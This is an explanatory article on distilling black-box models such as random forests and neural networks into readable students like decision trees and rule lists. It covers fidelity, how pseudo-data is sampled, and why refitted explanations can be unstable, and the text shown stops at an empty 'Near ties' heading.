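# Explaining black-box models by distilling them into simple ones, and why the explanations can be unstable

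## What does it mean to explain a black box with a simpler model?

In model distillation, an analyst explains a complicated predictive model by fitting a simple model to its predictions and then reading the simple one. The complicated model, called the *teacher*, might be a neural network or an average over hundreds of decision trees. A computer can produce its output instantly, but no person can follow the arithmetic well enough to find a reason for that output. The simple model, called the *student* or surrogate, might be a short decision tree or a list of if-then rules. The analyst fits the student to the teacher's outputs instead of the observed outcomes used to fit most predictive models, so a pattern in the student should also be a pattern in the teacher's behaviour. However, the student can differ each time the analyst fits it, even when the teacher has not changed, and the explanation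 may then depend more on chance than on the teacher.

A black box is a model whose workings a person cannot read. Other methods of explaining one score the input features by importance or plot how the prediction changes with a single feature. A student offers more, at least in principle, because it is a complete predictor. As Vidal and Ferry (2026) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a survey of the field, users can reason directly with the student instead of the teacher.

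### A forest that predicts malignancy

In *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) use 961 records of breast masses seen on mammograms, collected by the Institute of Radiology at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg between 2003 and 2006. Each record gives the patient's age, the shape, margin and density of the mass, a radiologist's overall assessment, and whether the mass was malignant or benign. They turn the descriptions into yes/no features such as "irregular shape", "spiculated margin" (an edge with spikes radiating from it) and "age 60 or over", then train a random forest as the teacher to predict malignancy. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees whose predictions are averaged. Each tree is trained on a random part of the records, and the features it may use are also partly random. Most of the evidence on unstable students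 comes from similar teachers and from tables like this one, with one row per case.

Distillation is useful when an analyst wants to keep a more accurate model but also have one that people can read. The alternative is to train a single readable tree directly on the patients, without a forest, and sometimes that is the right choice. Vidal and Ferry cite the argument that in high-stakes settings, a model that people can read from the start is preferable wherever it is good enough. But they also observe that a single tree is rarely competitive on complex prediction tasks, where forests and boosted trees (collections in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones) still predict best.

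Getting more labels from patients would require more biopsies, but the forest can return a prediction for any record, including a made-up one. The analyst can take a real record, alter it a little at random, and save the forest's prediction for the altered version. Artificial inputs paired with the teacher's predictions are called *pseudo-data*, and only computing time limits how many the analyst can make.

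*Fidelity* is the closeness of the student's predictions to the teacher's on a stated set of inputs. If the forest and the tree give the same label to 92 of 100 patients, the tree's fidelity on those patients is 92%. Accuracy is a different quantity, since it compares predictions with what the patients really had, and a student with perfect fidelity copies every one of the teacher's mistakes. The set of inputs matters as well: a tree can match the forest on typical patients and part from it on unusual ones. Vidal and Ferry write the general problem as

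$$\min_{g}\; L(g,h) + \lambda R(g)$$

where $h$ is the teacher, $g$ is the student, $L$ measures their disagreement and $R$ measures how complicated the student is, for instance by its number of leaves. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much fidelity the analyst will give up for a shorter explanation. Without the second term, the best student would often be too large to read.

A *global surrogate* is a student that describes the teacher over all inputs. For the mammography forest, this would be a single tree covering all patients. A *local surrogate* describes the teacher only near one input. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying explanations, uses a similar recipe for both. For a global surrogate, the analyst fits a tree to the black box's predicted labels instead of the true ones. For a local surrogate, the analyst picks one case, generates a neighbourhood of similar cases, has the black box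 label them and fits the tree to those labels. The resulting explanation is valid for that one case. LIME, the best-known local method, does much the same with a small linear model. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate may smooth away distinct regimes. For example, if the forest treated the margin of a mass one way in younger patients and another way in older ones, a short global tree could blur the two into a rule that fits neither group. A local surrogate would avoid this but would not explain the prediction for the next patient.

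### How to read a decision tree, and how one grows

A decision tree is a flowchart that starts at the top, or root, with a question about one feature. The answer leads down one of two branches to another question, and so on to an end point, or leaf, which holds the prediction. In one tree that Zhou, Xu and Hooker distilled from their forest, the root question is whether the mass has an irregular shape. On both branches, the next question is whether its margin is circumscribed, meaning smooth and sharply bounded. The four questions at the third level are whether the patient is 60 or over, whether the margin is spiculated, whether the shape is oval, and whether the patient is between 30 and 45. These three levels of questions sort every patient into one of eight leaves. A reader would naturally conclude that the forest depends first on shape and then on margin. Readers draw such conclusions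 from the student's *structure*, which Zhou, Xu and Hooker define for trees as the feature used at each split, disregarding the exact cut-off values.

The standard algorithm for growing a tree, CART, is greedy. It starts with all the data at the root, tries every available question, keeps the one that best separates the classes at that step, then repeats this within each branch. It never goes back to check whether a worse first question would have allowed better ones later.

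To rank the questions the algorithm needs a measure of how mixed a group of cases is, and a common choice is the Gini index. If class $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of a group, the index is

$$g = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2 .$$

This is the chance that two cases drawn at random from the group (with replacement) belong to different classes. With two classes, malignant with share $p$ and benign with share $1-p$, it reduces to $2p(1-p)$. It is 0 when all cases belong to one class and peaks at 0.5 when the two classes are equally common. In distillation, the shares come from the teacher. *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) uses the class probabilities that the forest predicts, so $p$ is the average predicted probability of malignancy in the group.

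To illustrate the calculation, suppose there are only two yes/no features, A and B, and their four combinations are equally common. The teacher's probability of malignancy is 0.9 when both are present, 0.6 with A alone, 0.5 with B alone and 0.1 with neither. The average is 0.525, so the root's Gini index is 2 × 0.525 × 0.475 = 0.499. A split on A puts 0.9 and 0.6 on one side, with mean 0.75, and 0.5 and 0.1 on the other, with mean 0.30. A split on B pairs 0.9 with 0.5 and 0.6 with 0.1.

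| Split on | Mean probability if present | Mean probability if absent | Gini index of the two groups | Average of the two | Gini gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.375 and 0.420 | 0.398 | 0.101 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.420 and 0.455 | 0.438 | 0.061 |

The Gini gain is the root's index minus the average index of the two groups, weighted by their size. Here the groups are equal in size, so the gain is half the squared difference between their means. That difference is 0.45 for A and 0.35 for B, so A has the larger gain and the tree splits on A. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker use "Gini gain" for the weighted average itself, which they minimise. Both definitions rank the splits the same way, because the root's index is the same for every split.

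If the tree continues for one more level, it splits on B in both branches, and its four leaves reproduce the teacher's four probabilities exactly. A tree with B at the root and A below it has the same four leaves, so the two trees give identical predictions for every possible patient. Yet they would lead readers to different conclusions about whether A or B matters most to the teacher. The greedy rule is the only reason A is at the root of the first tree. In this example, the two gains differ enough that a moderate amount of pseudo-data would be sufficient to identify the larger one. With real teachers, the best candidate splits can have nearly equal gains, and the choice between them may then depend on the random draw of pseudo-data.

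### Other readable students

A rule list is a series of if-then rules checked in order, and the first rule that applies to a case determines its prediction. Zhou, Xu and Hooker give an example for predicting malignancy. If a patient is 60 or over and the margin is ill-defined, the risk is 90%. Otherwise, if the shape is irregular, the risk is 82%. Otherwise, if the margin is spiculated, the risk is 45%. For everyone else, it is about 6%. They fitted this list to the patient records, not to the forest, but a student rule list has the same form.

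In an additive model, each feature contributes an amount that doesn't depend on the other features, and the prediction depends on the sum. This makes the model easy to read but limits the patterns it can represent. In the invented case above, the presence of A raises the probability by 0.4 when B is present and by 0.5 when B is absent, so no plain sum of an A part and a B part can match all four probabilities.

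To find a symbolic formula, an algorithm searches mathematical expressions for a short one that fits. For the mammography forest, a search limited to addition and multiplication produced several formulas, including a weighted sum of irregular shape, circumscribed margin and age 60 or over, plus a constant.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers were extracting readable rules from neural networks by the early 1990s, but most of their methods restricted how the network could be built or trained. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, from the middle of that decade, presented TREPAN, an algorithm without those restrictions. TREPAN treats the network as an oracle that labels any input, real or generated, and grows a decision tree from those labels. Craven and Shavlik pointed out that it would work just as well on other opaque models. They capped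 the trees at 15 internal nodes so that people could understand them.

Their results also show that a tree trained to imitate a neural network can be more accurate than one trained on the data alone. On a heart-disease data set of 303 patients, the neural networks were right on 84.5% of test cases. Trees from C4.5, a standard tree-growing program that used only the patient data, were right on 71.0%. The TREPAN trees were right on 81.8% and agreed with the networks on 94.1%. On a second task, recognizing stretches of DNA called promoters, the extracted trees' accuracy (87.6%) was slightly higher than their fidelity, or agreement with the networks (85.7%). Both data sets are small, and the gain over ordinary trees on the promoter task was not statistically significant.

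In a separate line of work, Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil introduced model compression in 2006. They wanted to reduce the computation needed to use large ensembles (collections of models that predict jointly), not to make them interpretable. As Ba and Caruana describe it in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, the method passes unlabelled data through the ensemble, collects its scores, and trains a small neural network on them. The small networks had a thousandth of the parameters and were often just as accurate.

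In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed this approach further and called their version "distillation". On a standard test of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's output probabilities, it made 74. In a speech-recognition experiment, they distilled ten networks into one, which kept more than 80% of the ensemble's improvement in accuracy on individual frames of sound. That network had about 85 million parameters, so it was no easier to interpret, though it took much less computation to run than all ten.

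The name is now used for both kinds of work, and Vidal and Ferry list the 2015 paper among methods for producing interpretable surrogates, although its students were neural networks. Stability matters more when the aim is explanation, because somebody intends to read the student's structure. An engineer who compresses a model does not care which of two equally accurate students training produces, because nobody will look inside.

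### Replacing the teacher and explaining it

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker distinguish two uses of a readable student such as a decision tree. In one, the tree replaces the forest and makes the predictions from then on. The path from root to leaf then shows exactly how each prediction was made, even though chance may have determined which question is at the root. In the other use, the forest continues to make the predictions, and the tree is used to explain the forest. Readers will now take the root question as a fact about the forest, and Zhou, Zhou and Hooker argue that such an explanation has to be reproducible. An analyst who draws new pseudo-data and repeats the whole fitting procedure (a *refit*) should get the same structure. If the explanation can change by chance while the prediction stays the same, they think it reasonable to call the explanation spurious.

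Their two case studies fall roughly on either side of this distinction. One concerns an 88-question screening questionnaire for severe depression, which 836 people had answered. The researchers distilled a forest trained on the answers into a tree that needs at most five questions and agrees with the forest about 90% of the time. A psychiatrist can use the tree in place of the full questionnaire. If a refit produced a different set of five questions with the same agreement, the first set would still be usable for screening, and its explanation to a patient ("you answered these questions in this way") would still be correct.

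For the other study, they trained a forest to predict whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend, then distilled it into a tree that people could examine for explicit racial bias. Here the tree is evidence about the forest. If race appeared as a split in one refit of the tree but not in the next, whether an auditor reported bias would depend on which tree they saw, even though the forest had not changed.

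The same tree can either explain a forest or replace it, depending on how people use it. If a hospital kept its forest but printed the tree's path next to every prediction, it would be using the tree to explain the forest, even if the printout looked like a decision procedure. For some patients, the printed path would end in a different answer from the forest's.

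## How is a readable student fitted to a teacher?

To distill a teacher, the analyst chooses which of its outputs to copy and which inputs to query it on, fits a student of limited size, and measures fidelity on inputs not used in the fitting. The choice of inputs deserves the most care, because a student fitted to badly chosen inputs can agree closely with the teacher on them but hardly at all on real cases.

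### Which output to copy

The mammography forest can return a label (malignant or benign) or a probability. The label is simpler to copy but carries less information. In the invented example with features A and B, the teacher's probability of malignancy was 0.9 with both present, 0.6 with A alone, 0.5 with B alone and 0.1 with neither. Suppose the teacher calls a case malignant when the probability is above 0.5. Cases with A are then malignant and cases without A are benign, so a tree with a single split on A reproduces every label. The explanation then omits B, although B's presence raises the probability by 0.3 or 0.4. This omission is acceptable if doctors act only on the label, but if they also look at the probability, the student should copy the probability.

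Researchers do both. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker fitted their trees to the forest's probabilities, while Zhou, Xu and Hooker use its labels and score each student by the cross-entropy loss

$$l = -\big[F(x)\log S(x) + (1-F(x))\log(1-S(x))\big],$$

where $F(x)$ is the forest's label, 0 or 1, and $S(x)$ is the probability that the student gives to label 1. When the forest's label is 1, a student that gives it a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.3.

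Some teachers return a score on their own scale, and the student is then usually fitted by minimizing the squared difference between its score and the teacher's. This can mislead the student when equal differences in score don't reflect equal differences in risk. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) audited four risk scores from policing, criminal justice and lending, including a Chicago Police score from 0 to 500 for the chance that a person will be involved in a shooting. The actual risk hardly changed with the score below about 350, then climbed steeply. A student fitted to the raw scores would treat the difference between 100 and 300 as large, even though the risk was almost the same. Tan and colleagues therefore transformed the scores first, using an increasing function that made them linear in the log-odds of the outcome.

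### Where to query the teacher

The obvious inputs for fitting the student are the teacher's own training cases, which are realistic but may be few. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) explains a forest that predicts diabetes risk and was trained on 404 patients. A tree divides its data at every split, so five levels of even splits would leave about 13 patients in each group, which is little data for choosing the next split.

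Zhou, Xu and Hooker generate most of their pseudo-data with a kernel smoother, which makes new inputs by adding noise to real ones. For a continuous feature, they add random noise to the real value and set the spread of the noise (the bandwidth) to 2. They flip a yes/no feature with probability 0.1. Where several yes/no columns encode one category, such as the shape of a mass, they change the whole category with probability 0.1, so no artificial mass is both oval and irregular. If a record has five such features and each changes independently, 59% of the artificial records will match the real record on all five and another 33% will differ in one. The bandwidth has to suit the units, since noise of size 2 barely changes a feature measured in hundreds but swamps one measured in fractions.

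Independent sampling is a cruder method, in which the analyst fits a separate distribution to each feature, such as a bell curve for a continuous one or a table of frequencies for a category, and draws each value without regard to the others. Every value is plausible on its own, but the combinations may never occur. A second data set in the same study describes cell nuclei by features that include radius, perimeter and area, which rise and fall together in real nuclei. Independent draws can produce a nucleus with a large radius and a tiny area. The forest will still return a prediction for it, so the student partly describes the forest's predictions for cells that cannot exist. Zhou, Xu and Hooker see some advantage in the wider coverage because it can make rival students easier to tell apart, but they concede that the students may differ only on combinations that are unlikely in practice.

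Generative models represent all the features jointly, so that artificial rows can keep the links between them. Zhou, Xu and Hooker mention several based on neural networks, including generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders. Bastani and colleagues use a simpler one, a mixture of bell curves with density

$$p(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \phi_j \prod_{i=1}^{d} \mathcal{N}(x_i;\, \mu_{ji}, \sigma_{ji}^2).$$

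To draw a row, the computer picks one of $K$ clusters, choosing cluster $j$ with probability $\phi_j$, and then draws each of the $d$ features from that cluster's bell curve for that feature. The features are independent within a cluster, but large radii can still go with large areas because one cluster can have a high mean for both. This mixture only roughly approximates real patients, and Bastani and colleagues suggest more expressive input distributions for future work.

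### Querying without the training data

Sometimes an analyst has the teacher but none of its data, for example because the records are confidential. Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, give an example where this led to a badly misleading tree. Their teacher was a neural network that predicts whether credit-card clients in Taiwan will default on a payment. The data set has 30,000 clients and 23 features, including payment history. To distil the network into a decision tree, they generated 10,000 artificial clients, drawing each feature's values from a randomly chosen type of distribution.

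The root of the tree splits clients by whether one past monthly payment was above 373,000, and every leaf on the high side predicts no default. Only 6 of the 30,000 real clients had made such a payment, yet a reader would conclude from the tree that the network predicts no default for anyone who once made a large payment, whatever their record of missed ones. Of the other real clients, 29,928 end up in a single leaf that predicts default, although about 78% of all the real clients did not default. The tree's predictions matched the network's for 82.7% of the artificial clients and 25.3% of the real ones.

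This tree's fidelity was unusually low. Over ten repeats of the same procedure, fidelity on real clients averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of about 18 points. Marton and colleagues also tried drawing every feature from one fixed distribution, either uniform between 0 and 1 or a standard bell curve. The table gives the average fidelity on real test cases for four of their eight data sets.

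| Data set | Randomly chosen distributions | Uniform | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card default | 69.2% | 74.8% | 34.3% |
| Heart disease | 74.7% | 85.7% | 80.3% |
| Breast cancer (diagnostic) | 56.4% | 37.9% | 33.4% |
| House loans | 77.1% | 96.9% | 59.8% |

No recipe was always best, and an analyst without real cases cannot tell which one to use. Marton and colleagues also found that using more than 10,000 queries did not improve fidelity.

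Their own method explains a network without querying it. They train a second neural network, the I-Net, on the parameters of many networks fitted to synthetic data. Given the parameters of a new network, the I-Net outputs a decision tree. For the credit-card network, this tree splits first on whether the latest payment was at least three months late, which is far more sensible, and its fidelity on real clients was 75.8%. Across the eight data sets, the I-Net's trees averaged 86.2% fidelity, compared with 73.2% for the best of the three sampling recipes, although sampling did better on two of the data sets. The method needs the network's parameters, so it does not work on a true black box.

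Looking inside the teacher can also make distillation faster, at least in theory. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents an algorithm that uses a neural network's internal structure, as well as its answers, to turn it into a decision tree in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the size of the problem. The best known algorithms for learning a tree from data or queries are slower.

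### Limiting the size and checking the fidelity

The size limit reflects what a person can read. Zhou, Xu and Hooker limit trees to three levels of questions, rule lists to three rules, and formulas to an equally shallow structure. Bastani and colleagues gave their readers trees with 31 nodes. An analyst would like the student with the lowest loss within the limit, but the standard algorithms may not find it. Vidal and Ferry class greedy tree growing as a heuristic, a method that usually gives a good answer but cannot show that it is the best one.

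A fidelity check on fresh pseudo-data will expose a student that has merely memorised its sample, but it can miss a mistake like the one in the credit-card example, where fidelity on the artificial clients looked good. Finding that kind of mistake requires checking the student on real cases.

The share of matching labels can overstate how well a student imitates its teacher when one label is rare. If a teacher calls 12% of patients high-risk, a student that calls everyone low-risk agrees with it on 88% of them but explains nothing. Bastani and colleagues therefore report the F1 score for two-class problems. It is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the student's high-risk patients whom the teacher also calls high-risk, and the share of the teacher's high-risk patients whom the student also calls high-risk. It runs from 0 to 1, and the student that calls everyone low-risk scores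 0. For teachers that return numerical scores, the usual measure is the root-mean-square error, which is roughly the typical difference between the student's score and the teacher's.

### Trees that generate data where they are short of it

An ordinary decision-tree algorithm chooses the lower splits using only the few training cases that reach them. Before splitting a node, TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's algorithm from the 1990s, generates more inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that node and labels them with the neural network. Its splits can combine several features, for instance by testing whether at least two of three conditions hold. This lets a small tree copy more of the network's behavior but makes each split harder to read.

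Bastani and colleagues developed the same idea further. They draw inputs directly from the part of the distribution inside the branch. Breiman and Shang's older method, born-again trees, draws from the whole distribution and discards inputs that do not reach the node in question, so after five even splits only one draw in 32 would be kept. The conditions on a path confine each feature $i$ to a range from $s_i$ to $t_i$, and it is easy to sample from a bell curve cut off at both ends. The clusters only need new weights, with the weight of cluster $j$ proportional to $\phi_j \prod_i q_{ji}$, where $q_{ji}$ is the chance that a value drawn from that cluster's bell curve for feature $i$ falls between $s_i$ and $t_i$. The product of the $q_{ji}$ is the share of cluster $j$ that lies inside the branch. At each leaf the algorithm draws a fixed number of new inputs (1,000 for the diabetes forest),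 gets the teacher's labels and estimates the Gini gain of every possible split, weighted by how often cases reach that leaf. It then splits the leaf with the largest gain and repeats until the tree reaches its permitted size.

With a random forest as the teacher and a breast-cancer data set of 569 cases, the trees had an F1 score of 0.957 against the forest's predictions, slightly better than CART's 0.945. The improvement was larger on a prostate-cancer data set with only 97 cases, where the scores were 0.900 and 0.818, as one would expect if the main benefit is to make up for scarce data.

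The tree for the diabetes forest unexpectedly rated patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low-risk if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, and as high-risk otherwise. A physician knew of no medical link, but suggested that patients with these diagnoses had at least seen a doctor in the past year, who may have advised them on how to avoid diabetes. The pattern was also present in the forest and in the patient data, so the distillation did not create it. A hospital that followed the forest could have withdrawn preventive care from patients who were doing well because of that care. A standard ranking of features by importance would have missed the pattern, since none of the diagnoses was among the forest's top 40 features.

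It is less clear how much a reader should infer from the order of the questions. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), a shorter presentation of the method, recommends greedy growing partly because it puts more relevant features higher in the tree. This is true if "relevant" means having the largest gain at that step. But in the example with A and B, a tree with B at the root made exactly the same predictions as the tree with A at the root.

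### Additive students and the audit of a score

Companies that sell risk scores often keep the model private and do not let outsiders query it. An auditor may have only a table of people with their features, their scores and what later happened to them. Tan and colleagues fit two models to such a table, a student that copies the scores and a second model that predicts the actual outcomes. Both are additive models,

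$$g(y) = c + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j),$$

where $c$ is a constant, $f_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$, which the auditor can draw as a curve, and $f_{ij}$ is an optional extra contribution from a pair of features. For scores, $g(y)$ is the score itself, and for yes/no outcomes it is the log-odds. Because the contributions add up, the auditor can subtract one model's curve for age from the other's. Where the difference is positive, the score assigns more risk to people of that age than the outcomes support. Tan and colleagues put a confidence interval around the difference so that readers do not mistake noise for a real gap.

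They first tried the method on scores whose workings they partly knew. One was a published formula for predicting whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. The student, fitted to 126,457 stops with 40 features, recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other feature a weight of 0. For the Chicago score, they gave the student 16 features, only eight of which the police say the score uses. The student's curves for the other eight, which include race and sex, were flat.

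Tan and colleagues then audited COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending that Broward County used. The student and the outcome model showed similar effects for previous offences but different effects for race. COMPAS rated African Americans as higher-risk, and white defendants as lower-risk, than the outcomes supported. They point out that the outcomes may themselves reflect past discrimination.

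This student's fidelity was poor, with a root-mean-square error of 2.01 on a scale from 1 to 10. A random forest trained to copy the same scores did no better, at 2.02, which suggests that the additive form was not the problem. The amount of data was not the problem either, since adding about 3,000 scored defendants reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98. Tan and colleagues suspected that COMPAS uses information missing from the table, and tested this by comparing the student's errors with those of the outcome model. If the score depends on a missing feature that also helps to predict reoffending, the two models should tend to make their largest errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores.

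The finding about race therefore calls for caution, because a missing feature correlated with race could account for some of the difference. Tan and colleagues say they cannot settle on one explanation without further tests. They also deliberately include race in the student, even where the teacher may not use it. A sloping race curve shows that the teacher's scores differ by race among people who are otherwise alike in the table, but not that the teacher uses race as an input.

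### Falling rule lists and formulas

In a falling rule list, the risk never rises from one rule to the next, so the first rule picks out the highest-risk patients. If $r_h$ is the risk score for rule $h$, then $r_{h+1} \le r_h$ for each consecutive pair of rules. The mammography list in the previous section has this form. A falling list suits a clinic that wants to find its most urgent cases first, but it cannot begin by setting aside an obviously safe group, even if that would be the quickest way to copy the teacher.

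Wang and Rudin, who introduced these lists in 2015, fit them by Bayesian sampling. The algorithm moves at random from one list to another and spends more time on those that are more probable given the data. Zhou, Xu and Hooker found that it often gets stuck among similar lists, so they run it on ten sets of pseudo-data, take 1,000 lists from each run and pool them as candidates. The lists accept only yes/no conditions, so the analyst must first divide continuous features into intervals.

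A rule list is harder to read than it looks, because each rule applies only to the cases that every earlier rule has missed. In the mammography list, the 82% risk for an irregular shape leaves out patients who are 60 or over with an ill-defined margin, so it is not the risk for all patients with irregular masses. Bastani and colleagues tested 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning on a tree and an ordinary rule list for the diabetes forest. When a question required working out which lines of the list applied to patients who take arthritis medication, 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% on the matching question about the tree.

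Symbolic regression produces a formula by a process modelled on evolution. The computer stores each formula as a small tree, with operations at the branching points and features or constants at the ends. It starts with a large random population of formulas and makes new ones by altering a part at random or by swapping parts between two formulas. It keeps those that best match the teacher and repeats this for a set number of generations. Zhou, Xu and Hooker started with 10,000 formulas in their experiments. They allowed only addition and multiplication, because searching with more operations would have taken too much computation.

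A reader can see from the result which features matter and whether they are added or multiplied. Zhou, Xu and Hooker treat two formulas as the same structure if they differ only in their numbers or in how they are written, so $x+y$ and $y+x$ count as one. A reader given only the structure "irregular shape plus circumscribed margin plus age 60 or over" therefore needs the fitted coefficients to know whether a circumscribed margin raises or lowers the predicted risk.

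Zhou, Xu and Hooker compare rule lists and formulas by their structure but report no fidelity figures for either, so it is hard to tell how much agreement with the teacher these students lose by being short. Bastani and colleagues compare rule lists (not falling rule lists) with their own trees and find that the trees copy the diabetes forest substantially better.

### Soft decision trees

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, wanted to express what a neural network has learned as a series of decisions, because a person can follow a path through a tree more easily than activity spread across a network. In their trees, a node does not send a case firmly left or right. It computes a weighted sum of all the features and turns it into a probability of going right,

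$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(w_i \cdot x + b_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $w_i$ holds one weight for each feature, $b_i$ is a constant and a larger $\beta$ makes the decision closer to a firm yes or no. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities. The tree can average all its leaves, weighted by the chance of reaching each one, or use only the leaf at the end of the most probable path. Frosst and Hinton suggest the single path when the aim is explanation. The analyst fixes the depth in advance, and training then adjusts the weights at all the nodes together, so there is no greedy choice of one feature at a time.

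Frosst and Hinton report that a soft tree distilled from a network generalises better than one trained directly on the data. *A Survey of Techniques All Classifiers Can Learn from Deep Networks* (2019) notes that the distilled tree was still less accurate than the network. Marton and colleagues report fidelity for both soft and ordinary trees. On data about *Titanic* passengers, with uniform random queries, soft trees agreed with the network on 92.5% of test cases and ordinary trees on 86.1%.

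The soft tree has higher fidelity but is harder to read. On the credit-card data, which has 23 features, each node of a soft tree has 24 numbers, while a node of an ordinary tree has one feature and one cut-off. A reader can look for the largest weights, but can no longer follow a simple question at each step.

### Correcting a tree one disagreement at a time

Most of these methods fit the student all at once. *A Rectification-Based Approach for Distilling Boosted Trees into Decision Trees* (Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with an ordinary decision tree trained on the data and corrects it each time it disagrees with a stronger model, here a set of boosted trees.

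They illustrate this with an invented bank. The simple tree grants a loan if the customer earns over 30,000 and has repaid an earlier loan, or earns over 20,000 and has a permanent job. The boosted model grants a loan only if the customer earns over 30,000 and has a permanent job. For a customer who earns 25,000, has repaid a loan and has a permanent job, the tree grants the loan and the boosted model refuses it. The algorithm looks for a set of facts about this customer that fixes the boosted model's answer, whatever the other features are. Here income alone is enough, since the boosted model refuses everyone who earns 30,000 or less. The algorithm turns this into a rule, changes every leaf of the simple tree that conflicts with it and removes any questions that have become redundant. The change also corrects the tree's answer for customers on the same salary who have a permanent job but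 have never repaid a loan. The models now disagree only about customers who earn over 30,000 and have repaid a loan but lack a permanent job, and the algorithm will correct the tree if such a customer appears.

Every correction removes at least one disagreement and creates none. Retraining the tree on extra data doesn't guarantee this, and in the experiments it sometimes lowered the agreement. One experiment used data about 6,172 defendants, and the teacher was the researchers' own boosted model, not the COMPAS score. The starting tree had 63 nodes and agreed with the teacher on 93.25% of test cases. After 38 corrections, it had 193 nodes and agreed on all of them.

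The 100% fidelity was measured on the same test cases that triggered the corrections, so it doesn't measure fidelity on fresh inputs. For new defendants, the guarantee implies only that the corrected tree does no worse than the original.

The trees can also grow too large for anyone to read. On a biodegradation data set with 1,054 cases, the tree grew from 30 nodes to 57,826. Audemard and colleagues accept this because they intend the tree for use by a computer. In a fraction of a second, a program can find a minimal set of facts about a case that is enough to determine the tree's answer. On the defendants' data, the same task took 23 seconds on average with the boosted model. People would have to stop the corrections early to keep the tree readable, and Audemard and colleagues warn that the tree at that point can vary greatly depending on which cases have come up so far and which explanation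 was chosen for each.

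## Why do refits give different students, and how different are they?

An analyst who distills the mammography forest twice with the same settings can get two different trees because each run draws its own pseudo-data. Zhou, Xu and Hooker call this *Monte Carlo variability*. These differences come from the distillation alone, and the analyst can shrink them by drawing more pseudo-data. Students also vary for other reasons that more pseudo-data does not address.

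### Variation that more pseudo-data cannot remove

If the hospital had recorded a different 961 masses from the same population, the forest would have been somewhat different, and so would any tree that described it accurately. This is *teacher variability*, and only more training data can reduce it. An analyst could try to measure it by resampling the records many times, training a forest on each resample and distilling each forest. Zhou, Xu and Hooker warn that this may take too much computation and may give inconsistent estimates of the teacher's uncertainty. They leave teacher variability aside and study students of a fixed forest, as most work on the problem does.

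The training records can also influence the student without going through the teacher, because a kernel smoother makes pseudo-data by adding noise to those records. In the journal version of their paper on approximation trees, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker tested how much this matters. For each of two simulated prediction problems, they resampled 1,000 data points 100 times and distilled a tree each time. Trees fitted directly to the resampled points varied much more in structure than trees fitted to smoothed pseudo-data, and copied the teacher less well. However, the method for the smoothed-data trees also used a statistical test to decide when a split was uncertain and needed more pseudo-data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the smoothing.

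Some fitting algorithms are random themselves. Symbolic regression and the sampler for falling rule lists both search at random, so either can return two different students from identical pseudo-data. CART grows the same tree from the same data, except when two splits have exactly equal gains and the program picks one at random.

The student also depends on the query distribution and size limit, which the analyst chooses, so two analysts can get different explanations of the same forest. Larger students can differ in more ways. A tree with three levels has seven questions, and with the 30 features of the breast-cancer data, there are 30⁷, or about 22 billion, ways to assign a feature to each question. When Zhou, Xu and Hooker allowed seven levels on these data, even their method for stabilising students, with up to 100,000 pseudo-data points, did not seem to make the trees more reproducible.

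### Breiman's unstable procedures

Statisticians had described this problem well before anyone studied it in distillation. Breiman (1996), in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, called a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can cause large changes in the models it produces. He worked mainly with linear regression, where one way to get a simple model is to keep the few variables that predict best and drop the rest. Changing a single case can change the model selected. Ridge regression keeps every variable and shrinks the coefficients, so a small change in the data moves the model only slightly. Breiman also listed CART and neural networks as unstable.

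In one of his simulations, he removed each of 60 cases in turn and selected a six-variable model from the remaining 59. The resulting 60 models fitted the data about equally well, but their errors in estimating the true function varied about ten times as much as their fit did. An analyst looking only at the fit could not have known how much the models differed. When he repeated this with a method that shrinks coefficients smoothly, the fit and the errors varied by about the same amount.

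Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023) give the usual explanation for why refits differ in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*. Instability is common when many models have similar predictive power, because a slight change in the data can then switch the choice to a model with a very different structure.

Breiman cared about accurate prediction, and his remedy for instability was to perturb the data many times, refit the model each time and average the results. He acknowledged that the average is no longer simple, since a stabilised six-variable model usually contains many more than six variables. This remedy would defeat the purpose of distillation, because an average of many trees is about as hard to read as the forest it is supposed to explain. Breiman left open whether a single CART tree could be made more stable. An analyst distilling a forest can, however, use the forest to label more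 data, which Breiman's statistician could not do.

### Near ties

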